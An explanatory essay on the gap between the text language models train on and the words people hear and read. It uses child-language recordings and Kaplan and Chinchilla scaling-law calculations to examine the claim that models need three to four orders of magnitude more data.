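# The gap between the text language models need and the words people learn from, and the redundancy of internet text

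## The claim and the terms it uses

GPT models, the text-predicting programs behind ChatGPT, have learned from thousands to hundreds of thousands of times more words than a person hears and reads while growing up. Some people have used scaling laws, formulas fitted to the results of many training runs, to estimate that these models would need 1,000 to 10,000 times more text than they have already learned from to perform at human level.

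The *input gap* is the number of words a model has trained on divided by the number a person has heard and read. If a model has trained on 1 trillion words and a person has met 100 million, the input gap is 10,000. The *extra-data requirement* differs from the input gap. It is the number of words a scaling law implies a model would need to reach a stated target, divided by the number in a given training set. If the scaling law implies that the same model would need 1,000 trillion words to reach human-level performance, the extra-data requirement is 1,000.

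Anyone with reliable word counts can calculate an input gap. An extra-data requirement is an extrapolation to a model that nobody has trained, and it depends on the formula and the number used for "human level". A large value of one doesn't imply a large value of the other. A model could train on 10,000 times more words than a person and already match people on every test, so it would need no extra data. When both are large, they multiply, so the imaginary 1,000-trillion-word model would have trained on 10 million times as many words as the person.

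### Tokens, loss and scaling laws

An order of magnitude, which forum writers shorten to "OOM", is a factor of ten. Three orders of magnitude is 1,000 times and four is 10,000 times, so the top of the range "3 to 4 orders of magnitude" is ten times the bottom.

Word counts for models are usually given in tokens. A separate program cuts text into tokens before the model processes it, leaving common words whole and splitting rarer ones into pieces. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so a trillion tokens is roughly 750 billion words, a difference that hardly matters next to a factor of 1,000. In a footnote, *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) raises a mismatch that is harder to correct for. People meet language in a setting full of other information, while a model gets only the raw text, so a word heard while someone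 points at a dog is not obviously the same unit of experience as the word on a web page.

GPT models learn by next-token prediction. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next, and repeats this over the whole training set. The numbers it adjusts are the model's parameters, and a model's size is the number of parameters it has. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh guesses that today's largest models have roughly 5 trillion.

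Loss is the score for this prediction task, and lower is better. It measures how little probability the model gave, on average, to the token that came next, and is given here in units called nats. A model that gave the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.7 nats on that token. The loss is about 2.3 for a probability of one in ten, about 4.6 for one in a hundred, and zero for a probability of one. Researchers average these values over text that they kept out of training. Because the average is per token, it depends on how the text is split into tokens, and a loss per token is not comparable with a loss per letter.

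Loss also differs from ability, since a model can lower its loss by getting better at punctuation. But the two tend to move together. In *First principles on AI scaling*, dynomight plotted one against the other using BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks on which an expert should in principle score near 100 (people in practice score around 80). The curve suggested that accuracy climbs quickly once loss gets low enough, but it was fit to three models, and dynomight was highly uncertain about it. Any estimate of the text needed for "human level" has to assume some such relationship between loss and performance.

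To find a scaling law, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record the loss of each, and fit a formula to the results. The usual formula for loss has three parts:

- a part that shrinks as the model grows
- a part that shrinks as the training text grows, called the data term
- a part that does not shrink at all, called the irreducible loss

Some loss is irreducible because some text, such as the digits of a stranger's phone number, is unpredictable however much text a model trains on. The total loss is the sum of its terms, so a bigger model doesn't reduce the data term. To calculate an extra-data requirement, researchers choose a target loss and work out how much text would lower the data term enough to reach it.

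### How text came to look like the limit

According to OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, most of any added computing power should go to a bigger model and only a little to processing more text. GPT-3 followed that plan. A blog post written after GPT-3's release, *the scaling inconsistency*, explains why the plan could not work forever.

OpenAI had one formula for the best loss obtainable with a given amount of computing power, and another for the best loss that any model, however large, could obtain from a given amount of text. The recommended plan increased computing power much faster than text, so at some point the first formula gave a lower loss than the second allowed, and they could not both be right. The proposed explanation is that bigger models extract more from each token the first time they process it, but each token holds only so much. Once a model extracted nearly all of it on the first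 pass, only more text would lower the loss further. On OpenAI's plots, the full-sized GPT-3 was already close to that point.

The post then considered how much more text was available. GPT-3 had processed 300 billion tokens drawn from about 238 billion distinct ones, because it trained on some sources for more than one epoch (a full pass over a data set). The post put the whole of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, at 410 billion tokens and concluded that scaling on text alone would "not continue productively much past GPT-3". This forecast greatly underestimated the supply. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) reports that even open-source models now routinely train on trillions of words. The reasoning that the supply of text could limit scaling has held up better, because the next important result also pointed towards training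 on more text.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022), known as the Chinchilla paper after the model it describes, found that to make the best use of a given amount of computing power, training text should grow in proportion to model size. Under earlier scaling laws, text grew more slowly than model size. By the new standard, GPT-3 was too big for the amount of text it had trained on.

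In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on when transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, might arrive. In August 2022 she published an update that brought her even-odds date forward to about 2040, and a reader asked in the comments whether models would run out of data before then. An estimate at the time put publicly available text at about 3.2 trillion tokens, while the median transformative model in Cotra's report would need 22 trillion data points. That is about seven times the available text, far less than three orders of magnitude, though the report had used the older scaling laws, which called for less data. The reader also listed ways around the shortfall, such as using more computing power to make do with less text, or training on audio and video.

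People also disagreed about whether Chinchilla should make a forecast earlier or later. Cotra's report set the model's size by comparison with the brain, then used a scaling law to work out how much data it would need. On that method, Chinchilla means more data and a later date. One reader asked how discovering a more efficient way to train could push the date back when nobody has to use it. Someone replied that the effect depends on what is held fixed. Chinchilla calls for more text if model size is fixed, but less compute to reach the same result if the loss is fixed. This seems right, and it is one reason why estimates of the extra data needed are hard to compare unless they state the target.

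The most sceptical comment in the discussion rejected the whole inference from Chinchilla to human-level AI. Its writer argued that people beat language models on practical tasks after "only a few billion token equivalent", at least two orders of magnitude less data than the models use. The writer called internet-size data sets "mostly garbage" and said people learn from better material, sorted roughly from easy to hard and full of sights and sounds. On this view, a scaling law for one kind of model trained on unsorted web text needn't apply to anything else. The argument about people concerns the input gap, while the argument about the web, if correct, means the extra-data requirement is partly an artefact of bad data. The writer offered no measurement for "mostly garbage", but researchers can test the claim by training models on filtered and unfiltered text and comparing the results.

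The sceptics had the most trouble with a reply about the senses. One participant in the thread estimated that human experience amounts to about a million bits a second for a billion seconds, or 10<sup>15</sup> bits. Another asked how anybody could call people data-efficient when a childhood contains far more data than any language model's training set. The answer was that this is partly right. People first learn from a huge amount of low-value sensory data and only later from a much smaller amount of text, around 10<sup>10</sup> bits, and some of their apparent efficiency with words probably does come from knowing how the physical world behaves. But Helen Keller became an author after losing both sight and hearing in infancy, which suggests a limit to how much the senses can explain. Comparing how many words people and models learn from doesn't settle how much sensory data helps people learn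 language.

One participant expected the problem to fade because data efficiency had only just become worth working on, and said they would be surprised if data limits still seemed as prominent in 2025. Dwarkesh, writing after that date, doubts that training has become much more data-efficient and thinks developers have mostly broadened and improved the data instead. Gwern, an independent writer on AI, asks why networks need so much more data than people do and finds "many answers offered, none satisfactory".

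### Where "3 or 4 orders of magnitude" appears

The figure has no single origin. After GPT-3 came out, forum writers were already saying that it had trained on a few orders of magnitude more words than a person encounters in a lifetime, and they sometimes added that it would need many more to match human performance.

Researchers have stated the input gap most clearly. The BabyLM Challenge is a contest to train the best model on no more than 100 million words. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, its organisers, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2023), write that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while developers typically train modern models on "3 or 4 orders-of-magnitude more data". In their abstract, though, they write that models "require" that much. The evidence they cite is a count of what developers have used, which doesn't show that models need that much.

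The size of the gap also depends on the person chosen for comparison. Elsewhere in the same paper, Warstadt and colleagues compare models with an entire human lifetime instead of a childhood, and the gap drops to "hundreds of times". Dwarkesh uses newer models and gets a larger gap, close to a million times. *Baby Scale* (2026), which trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard, gives the less precise but hard to dispute figure of "many orders of magnitude".

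This also accounts for most of the difference between the sceptical commenter's two orders of magnitude and the organisers' three or four. The commenter allowed people a few billion tokens' worth of experience, and Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens are several hundred times that. The same training set is about 10,000 times as large as 100 million words. The two sides disagree about what should count towards a person's total, not about how much text the model trained on.

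### Three senses of redundancy

People who say that internet text is redundant can mean at least three things.

*Copied text* is wording that appears in more than one place, such as a news agency story on fifty newspaper sites or a cookie notice on a million pages. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies from a training set.

*Repeated content* is the same information in different words. Ten thousand people have written their own explanation of how to boil an egg, and a program that looks for matching passages will keep nearly all of them. A comment under *the scaling inconsistency* says that much of the structure of language is repetitive, so further examples of a pattern teach a model little once it has learned that pattern, while rare instances of important ideas are hard to find in the same data. On this view, a data set can keep growing long after the amount of useful information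 in it has nearly stopped increasing.

*Statistical predictability* is a property of English itself. After "q" the next letter is almost always "u", and after "once upon a" most readers can supply the next word. Information theorists also call this redundancy, and even a sentence nobody has written before has plenty of it. Language models learn from this predictability. Text without any would be random characters, and a model would learn nothing from it. So if English is, say, half redundant in this sense, it doesn't follow that half of the web is worth deleting.

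Below, "redundancy" on its own means copied text or repeated content, where the training set already contains the same words or the same information. The third sense is called "predictability".

People do confuse these senses in practice. One reader of the same post suggested running a small model over Common Crawl and discarding whatever it predicted too easily, which uses predictability as a sign of repeated content. Another pointed out that this filter would keep random noise, which is among the hardest text to predict. Such noise is useless, but it isn't redundant, because nothing else in the data set resembles it. "Garbage" is therefore a complaint about quality, and it could apply to a data set with no duplicates.

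## How many words people and models learn from

Measuring the input gap requires a word count for a model and one for a person. Some developers publish the count for their models. Nobody has counted all the words one person heard and read up to adulthood, so researchers estimate the total by recording children for a day or so and multiplying the count.

### The words children hear

In the 1980s, researchers visited 42 families for an hour a month, then spent four more years transcribing and analysing the tapes. They usually came in the early evening, when families talk more than average, so scaling the hour up to a day probably inflated the totals. Most later studies use an automated system called LENA (Language Environment Analysis). The child wears a small recorder in a front pocket all day. Software sorts the sound into categories such as adult speech, the child's own voice, other children,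 television and noise. It then estimates the number of adult words from the pattern of consonants and vowels, without identifying the words themselves.

Two studies of language models both start from LENA recordings of 329 English-speaking families around Denver, with children between two months and four years old. The families made 3,213 usable recordings from 2006 to 2009, with an average of 12,709 adult words in a 12-hour day. Parents talked more in the first few months, but after that the average barely changed with age. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (Chang and Bergen, 2021) rounds the figure to 13,000 words a day, or 19 million in the first four years. Warstadt and colleagues instead use 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12, which they rounded up to the 100 million words that BabyLM entrants may use.

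The number of words children hear varies widely. *How many words are Australian children hearing in the first year* gives an average of 16,846 adult words for 227 six-month-olds, with counts from 2,958 to 39,583. Some of that spread comes from differences between days. When the Denver families recorded twice, four weeks apart, the two word counts correlated at only 0.44, so a child who hears 3,000 words on the day of the recording may hear far more the next week.

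The software also makes mistakes. An early check against 70 hours of human transcripts found its word counts 2% too low on average, but a later check on 23 families found them 47% too high. The counts exclude television and other devices, as *The home language environment and early language ability in rural Southwestern China* explains. They also exclude other children and miss adults who are too far away or who talk over somebody else. *Beyond adult speech* argues that researchers should take other children's speech seriously, partly because later-born children learn some words earlier than first-borns do.

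These errors matter to people who study children, but they matter much less when estimating the input gap. Doubling the child's word count halves the gap, a change of less than a third of an order of magnitude.

Human transcripts give a somewhat higher figure. For *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, the psychologist Michael Frank pooled transcripts of 42 children from two older studies and got 1,537 words an hour. With 12 waking hours a day, that is about 561,000 words a month and 20 million by age three, compared with 14 million at the Denver rate. Frank puts a rough upper bound at 30 to 40 million. He checked four other sets of recordings and found no clear change in the hourly rate between 8 and 36 months, so multiplying the rate by age seems safe for toddlers, but applying it to a teenager is a guess.

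### Adding reading

People read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026). At that rate, they read 14,280 words in an hour, more than the average Denver child heard from adults in a day. Someone who reads for an hour a day reads 5.2 million words a year, which roughly doubles the number of words they take in.

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) uses 100,000 words a month as a low rate of speech and 1 million as a high one. These are about 3,300 and 33,000 words a day, not far from the quietest and most talkative days in the Australian recordings. Few people can have lived at either extreme for 20 years, so most should fall well inside the range.

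The totals below combine those rates with reading from age 10. They use the adult reading speed throughout, which is generous to a ten-year-old.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech heard | 100,000 words a month | 12,709 words a day | 1 million words a month |
| Reading from age 10 | none | 1 hour a day | 3 hours a day |
| Total by age 3 | 3.6 million | 14 million | 36 million |
| Total by age 13 | 16 million | 76 million | 200 million |
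| Total by age 20 | 24 million | 145 million | 400 million |

Most published figures for a 20-year-old are close to these. Frank gets 30 to 400 million words, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* gives the same range. Frank's high figure includes two or three 100,000-word books a week, which would take 14 to 21 hours a week to read at 238 words a minute. In an earlier estimate on his blog, Babies Learning Language, he assumed one book a week from age 10, doubled the reading "to be safe", and got 300 million. The blog Educating Silicon estimates 150 million for somebody who hears 5 million words a year and reads a book a week.

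The exception is *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models*, which puts the average college-aged person at about 350 million words. Someone who heard speech at the Denver rate would have to read for almost five hours a day from age 10 to 20 to reach that total. The estimate seems to fit a keen reader from a very talkative home better than an average person.

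### The words models train on

A model's word count can mean either the size of its training set or the amount of text it processed, including repeats. GPT-3 processed about 300 billion tokens. Frank's figure of 500 billion is probably the size of the collection OpenAI drew on. Educating Silicon quotes an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI, which Epoch labels "speculative", that GPT-4 processed 13 trillion tokens in two passes over its training set. That would make the training set about 5 trillion words.

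Counting every word a model processes, including repeats, seems the fairer comparison, because a child's total includes every repetition of "put your shoes on". But the organisers of the first BabyLM contest, in 2023, limited only the size of the training set, and entrants could train on it as many times as they liked. A model that made 20 passes over 100 million words processed 2 billion words, but still counted as having learned from a child-sized amount.

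Chinchilla, a 2022 model, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3, a 2024 open model (one whose parameters anyone can download), was trained on 15 trillion. Alibaba reports 36 trillion for Qwen3, its 2025 open model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish counts for their leading models, so any input gap quoted for those models is based on a guess.

The next table counts each token as three quarters of a word and divides the resulting word counts by the totals for people. The first three ratio columns use the middle estimates, and the last uses the high and low estimates for a 20-year-old.

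| Model | Tokens | Words | Age 3 | Age 13 | Age 20 | Age 20, high to low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 300 billion | 225 billion | 16,000 | 3,000 | 1,600 | 560 to 9,400 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1.4 trillion | 1.05 trillion | 75,000 | 14,000 | 7,200 | 2,600 to 44,000 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 15 trillion | 11 trillion | 800,000 | 150,000 | 78,000 | 28,000 to 470,000 |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 36 trillion | 27 trillion | 1.9 million | 360,000 | 190,000 | 68,000 to 1.1 million |

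The size of the gap depends most on which model is used in the comparison. The gap is 120 times larger for Qwen3 than for GPT-3. Comparing a model with a three-year-old instead of a 20-year-old makes the gap about 10 times larger, and the low and high estimates at age 20 differ by a factor of about 17.

Published estimates of the gap soon go out of date because newer models train on more text while people's input doesn't grow. Compared with a 13-year-old's input, "3 or 4 orders of magnitude" is about right for GPT-3 and Chinchilla, but the gap is more than five orders of magnitude for Llama 3 and Qwen3.

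### Why the published gaps differ

GPT-3 trained on about 2,000 times as many words as a baseline of 100 million, and Chinchilla on about 10,000 times as many, which fits the gap of 3 or 4 orders of magnitude that Warstadt and colleagues give. Their figure doesn't apply to all language models, though. They also mention BERT, an older and much smaller model that trained on just over 3 billion words, only about 30 times the baseline.

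*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports the same gap of three to four orders of magnitude, though models had grown much larger by then, because its experiments use Pythia, a family of small open models. Each Pythia model processed about 300 billion tokens, as many as GPT-3. The input gap in a recent paper may therefore not describe recent models.

Frank puts the gap between the number of words models and people learn from at four or five orders of magnitude in the text of his article, but at three to five in the caption to his graph. The ranges differ mostly because the text is mainly about children, while the graph runs to age 20. He estimates that a five-year-old has heard 6 to 60 million words, and dividing his figures for GPT-3 and Chinchilla by those gives ratios from about 8,000 to 170,000. A 20-year-old who reads a lot has encountered 400 million words, which lowers the ratio to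 between 1,250 and 2,500.

The largest estimate of the gap is harder to explain. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) says that models train on "trillions of words", five to six orders of magnitude more than a typical human learner. But the sentence before says that children meet fewer than 100 million words by age 13. One trillion words is four orders of magnitude more than that, and 10 trillion is five. A gap of six would take 100 trillion words, nearly four times Qwen3's total. The estimate does fit a much younger child. Warstadt and colleagues treat 10 million words as the input of the first two to five years, and 1 to 10 trillion words is five to six orders of magnitude more. Either the estimate is a mistake or it refers to preschoolers.

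At the other end, a forum commenter in 2022 estimated that people learn from a few billion tokens and models from at least 100 times as many. Nobody could hear and read a few billion tokens by age 20. Someone who read at adult speed for 16 hours a day from birth would reach 1.7 billion words, or about 2.2 billion tokens. The commenter must have counted something besides words, perhaps sensory input, since they wrote "token equivalent".

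Inner speech could also count toward the words people learn from. If people talk to themselves silently for much of the day at about reading speed, including it could add hundreds of millions of words or more and shrink the gap by up to a factor of ten. But people compose inner speech from language they already know. It most resembles the text a model writes when it answers questions, which nobody counts toward the model's training total.

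The case for counting what children say aloud is better. Frank kept the children's lines when he trained models on transcripts of family conversations, partly because children hear themselves speak and partly because deleting one side of every conversation would leave unnatural text.

### What the ratio does not show

The input gap doesn't measure how well a model learns from its text. Meta trained two versions of Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on the same 15 trillion tokens. They have the same input gap, but the larger one is more capable. *Reading Without a Reader* measured a similar difference in ability between two Pythia models using BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs that each contain one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The model with 160 million parameters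 scored 74%, and the one with 410 million scored about 80%.

Models also learn a wider range of things than any person does. Most people learn a language or two, while Qwen3's training text covers 119 languages and dialects. It also includes a lot of computer code and far more facts than one person could know. On the blog Babies Learning Language, Frank wonders whether models and children can even be compared when people expect ChatGPT to reason with all the internet's knowledge and a five-year-old to understand a single new task.

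This probably accounts for only part of the gap. Even if nine tenths of Llama 3's training text taught it things no single person learns, the remaining tenth would still be about 15,000 times as much language as a 13-year-old has encountered. This division is crude, because a web page about an obscure beetle also teaches English grammar. Frank expects a gap to remain even with fairer tests, because adults pass most of the tests researchers give to models despite having encountered far less language. He adds that even a child who hears very little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school. In 2023, he wrote that models trained on similar amounts of text could at best produce incoherent autocomplete. The BabyLM contest has since pursued this comparison.

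Dividing one total by another also treats every word as equally useful, which seems wrong for children. Chang and Bergen looked at when children and several kinds of model learn roughly 600 common words. Word frequency explained more than 90% of the variation in when the models learned each word, but about 1% for the children.

In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank fitted growth curves to the vocabularies of 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, and found that children need fewer and fewer examples to learn a word as they get older. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank then trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 24 million words of family conversation, roughly a three-year-old's input. The models didn't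 speed up with more text; each time the amount grew by a given factor, the part of the loss that training can remove fell by the same proportion.

By age 13, a child may have learned much more than five times as much from 76 million words as from the first 14 million. The evidence comes from parents' reports of which words their children say, and it can't separate the effects of a maturing memory from the effects of already knowing some language.

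## Calculating the extra data from a scaling law

People have based their calculations of the extra data needed on a target loss, a target amount of computing power, or the size of the human brain. Most of the results for GPT-3 are between 50 and 5,000 times more text, and for some targets the formulas have no solution.

The formulas and constants below come from published work. Any multiplier without a credited source is a new calculation, made by applying those formulas to GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens.

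### The Kaplan and Chinchilla formulas

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out the OpenAI laws that guided the design of GPT-3. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. For a large model with a limited amount of text, they found that

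L = (D<sub>c</sub> / D)<sup>0.095</sup>

- L is the loss, in nats per token.
- D is the number of tokens in the training set.
- D<sub>c</sub> is a constant, about 54 trillion tokens.

The exponent, 0.095, controls how quickly more text lowers the loss. Doubling the text multiplies the loss by 2<sup>-0.095</sup>, or about 0.94. Halving the loss therefore takes about ten and a half doublings, or 1,500 times as much text. D<sub>c</sub> depends on how a program cuts the text into tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues warn that its value has no fundamental meaning. D<sub>c</sub> cancels out when comparing two amounts of text.

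This formula has no term for irreducible loss, so with enough text the loss would fall to zero. That can't be right, because some text, such as a stranger's phone number, can't be fully predicted. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten before reaching zero, but they saw no sign of this in their runs.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the Chinchilla paper, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Their formula does have a floor:

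L = E + A / N<sup>0.34</sup> + B / D<sup>0.28</sup>

- N is the number of parameters.
- D is the number of tokens the model trains on, with each token used once.
- E is the irreducible loss, 1.69.
- A is 406.4 and B is 410.7. They set the size of the other two terms.

For GPT-3, the model-size term A / N<sup>0.34</sup> is 0.06 nats and the data term B / D<sup>0.28</sup> is 0.25. Adding the irreducible loss gives a total of 2.00. The data term accounts for about four fifths of the reducible loss. Making the model infinitely large and training it on the same text would lower the loss by only 0.06 nats.

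The two exponents, 0.095 and 0.28, are not directly comparable because Kaplan's applies to the whole loss and Chinchilla's only to the data term. Under the Chinchilla formula, doubling GPT-3's text would shrink the data term by 18% but the total loss by only 2%, because the data term is a small part of the total.

### Starting from a target loss

To find how much text a model needs, rearrange the Chinchilla formula so that D is on its own:

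D = [B / (L − E − A / N<sup>0.34</sup>)]<sup>1/0.28</sup>

Here L is the target loss. The part in round brackets is what remains for the data term after subtracting the irreducible loss and the model-size term from L. If it is zero or negative, no amount of text can reach the target. Halving GPT-3's loss to 1.00, which would take 1,500 times more text under Kaplan's formula, is impossible under Chinchilla's, because 1.00 is below the irreducible loss of 1.69.

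Making the data term k times smaller takes k<sup>1/0.28</sup>, or about k<sup>3.57</sup>, times as much text. This multiplier does not depend on the constants E, A and B or on the size of the model. Halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text, and making it five times smaller takes about 310 times as much.

Making the data term ten times smaller takes 10<sup>3.57</sup>, or about 3,700, times as much text. GPT-3 would need 1,100 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. The data term would fall from 0.25 to 0.025, and the total loss would fall from 2.00 to 1.78, or 11%.

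This is the simplest way to get "3 to 4 orders of magnitude" from a scaling law. Any target that makes the data term between 7 and 13 times smaller gives a figure in that range. The factor of ten is a round number, not derived from the formula. Whether it would bring a model to human level depends on how well people predict text, which can't be calculated from the formula.

The figure also applies only to GPT-3's training set. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as GPT-3, so reaching the same target would take about 31 times more text than Qwen3 has, assuming its text is as useful per token as DeepMind's.

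### The corrected Chinchilla constants

The exponent 0.28 turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the formula and got an exponent of 0.37 instead. They didn't have DeepMind's original results, so they recovered them from a chart in the paper, where each dot is a training run and its colour shows the loss. This gave 245 runs, with each loss accurate to about 0.01. They left out five runs that had very little text for the size of the model, then fitted the same formula to the other 240:

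L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N<sup>0.3478</sup> + 2085.43 / D<sup>0.3658</sup>

Part of the difference was due to rounding. Comments that DeepMind left in the source file of its paper give the exponent as 0.2849, which DeepMind rounded to 0.28 in the published text. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that this rounding makes the data term about 13% too large for a training set of 100 billion tokens. With the unrounded exponent, a tenfold cut in the data term takes 3,200 times more text instead of 3,700.

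The larger error was in the fitting. DeepMind's program adjusted the constants step by step to reduce the formula's errors, but it stopped before reaching the best values because DeepMind had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. One of the lead authors confirmed this. Stopping early also explains why the paper's margins of error were so small. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that margins that small would have required about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had fewer than 500.

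The corrected constants are also more believable because they give about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. The original formula gave about 70, which disagreed with the other two methods DeepMind had used to find the best balance between model size and text.

With an exponent of 0.3658, making the data term ten times smaller takes about 540 times as much text, which is about a seventh of the original figure. Raising or lowering the exponent by its standard error of 0.02 changes the multiple to about 390 or 780, respectively.

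Whether the correction reduces the text needed for human-level performance depends on how the target is defined. The original formula and the refit give GPT-3 nearly the same total loss, 2.00 and 2.01 nats, but they differ in how much of that loss more text could remove. The data term falls from 0.25 nats in the original to 0.13 in the refit, and the irreducible loss rises from 1.69 to 1.82. A tenfold cut in the data term therefore lowers the loss by less in the refit.

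For the same target loss, the refit gives a higher text requirement than the original fit. The next table shows how much text a model of GPT-3's size would need, as a multiple of GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens.

| Target loss | Original constants | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.95 | 2.3 times | 5 times |
| 1.90 | 6.5 times | 110 times |
| 1.85 | 28 times | only possible with a bigger model |
| 1.80 | 350 times | impossible |

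So, depending on the estimate, the correction makes the extra-data requirement seven times smaller or 17 times larger, or raises it from 350 to infinity. An estimate that starts from a measured human loss is the most sensitive to the constants, because the measured loss is a fixed number of nats that doesn't change with them. If that loss is near the irreducible loss, tiny errors change the estimate enormously. The standard error of the irreducible loss in the refit is 0.03 nats, more than twice the 0.013 nats that would remain of GPT-3's data term after a tenfold cut.

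### Newer values of the exponent

Researchers are still refitting these formulas and haven't settled on one exponent. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) refits the same Chinchilla runs but separates a model's width (the number of values it works with at each layer) from its depth (the number of layers). It also leaves out the runs with the least text because it judges that training had not yet settled into a steady trend. It finds a data exponent of 0.34, give or take 0.01, and argues that the true value is one third. If the exponent were exactly one third, a tenfold cut would take 1,000 times as much text.

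The data exponent differs for other kinds of text. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted the Chinchilla formula to 117 models trained on computer code and found a data exponent of 0.298 and an irreducible loss of only 0.22. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports an exponent of 0.874 for Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-style writing produced by a language model. With that exponent, 14 times more text would be enough.

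| Fit | Training text | Data exponent | Extra text for a tenfold smaller data term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | Mostly web pages and books | 0.28 | 3,700 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Same | 0.2849 | 3,200 times |
| *Scaling Laws for Code* | Computer code | 0.298 | 2,250 times |
| *Neural Scaling Universality* | Same as Hoffmann | 0.34 | 870 times |
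| Besiroglu and colleagues | Same as Hoffmann | 0.3658 | 540 times |
| *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage* | Cosmopedia | 0.874 | 14 times |

The Cosmopedia figure is probably a poor guide to web text. Text from a single language model is more uniform than text from millions of people, so a model may learn what it can from it sooner. The choice of training runs could also have affected the figure. The same paper fitted the formula twice to runs on Wikipedia, once with model size and the amount of text rising together and once with them varied separately. The constant A was 4.26 million in one fit and 239 in the other. When model size and the amount of text always rise together, it is hard to separate their effects on the loss, and calculating an extra-data requirement depends on separating them.

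Chinchilla's formula may also be too simple, because it uses the same data exponent for models of every size. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) compared it with two flexible machine-learning methods on the original Chinchilla runs and found that both fitted better. That is expected of methods with many more adjustable numbers, but the fits also suggested that the exponent changes with model size.

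*Scaling Laws for Code* reports the same thing using a formula called Farseer, which fits its runs slightly better than Chinchilla's does (an average error of 0.82% against 1.03%). In Farseer, the data exponent for code is about 0.39 for a model with 100 million parameters and 0.26 for one with a billion. Cutting the data term tenfold would take about 350 times more text for the smaller model and 7,500 times more for the larger one. Farseer also has no irreducible loss, while Chinchilla's formula does, even though their average errors on these runs differ by only about 0.2 percentage points.

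A scaling law can predict well near the data it was fitted to and still predict poorly far from it. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with Kaplan's way of joining the model-size and data terms. On one large set of runs, it has less than half of Chinchilla's error when predicting the loss of models trained on more text. For the most distant predictions, though, the error only falls from 2.46 to 2.32. Estimating the effect of 1,000 times more text means extrapolating much further than any of these tests did.

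I expect the exponent for ordinary web text to lie between 0.28 and 0.37, because three analyses of the same runs give values in that range, as do the code runs. Cutting the data term tenfold would then take between 500 and 3,700 times as much text.

### Starting from computing power

Soon after GPT-3 came out, Gwern estimated how much more computing power a human-level GPT would need. OpenAI had fitted a curve to the loss of its GPT-3 models:

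L = 2.57 × C<sup>-0.048</sup>

C is the computing power used in training, in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations a second for a day. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a figure Gwern also gives in the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. For that amount of computing power, the curve gives a loss of 1.73.

Gwern then assumed that people would score about half that, 0.86, and solved for C. The answer was 2.2 million times GPT-3's computing power. It is this large because the scaling law's exponent is small, so even 1,000 times more computing power lowers the loss by only 28%. Gwern estimated that the full amount would cost around $10 trillion at 2020 prices.

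The estimated 2.2-million-fold increase is in computing power, and how much extra text it implies depends on how the increase is split between a bigger model and more text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations, where N is the size of the model and D is the amount of text. If the text grows as the square root of computing power, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, the model and the text each grow by about 1,500 times. Kaplan and colleagues recommend an exponent of 0.27 for text instead of 0.5, which would make the model 43,000 times bigger, with about 50 times more text.

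The evidence favours the square root. Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for every run. The learning rate is how much each training step changes the model, and models do best when it falls gradually and reaches its lowest point as the text runs out. The schedule was too long for the shorter runs, which made training on less text look worse than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues say this contributed to the advice to put most extra computing power into bigger models. They tested the two recommendations with the same computing power, and a model of 2.8 billion parameters trained on more text beat one of 4.74 billion that followed the earlier advice.

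By Kaplan's formula for limited text, the figure of 50 is also too low to reach the target loss of 0.86. Fifty times GPT-3's text is about 15 trillion tokens, and the formula gives a loss of 1.13 for that amount, however large the model. Reaching 0.86 would take about 260 trillion tokens, or nearly 900 times what GPT-3 trained on. This is the conflict between OpenAI's two formulas that *the scaling inconsistency* pointed out.

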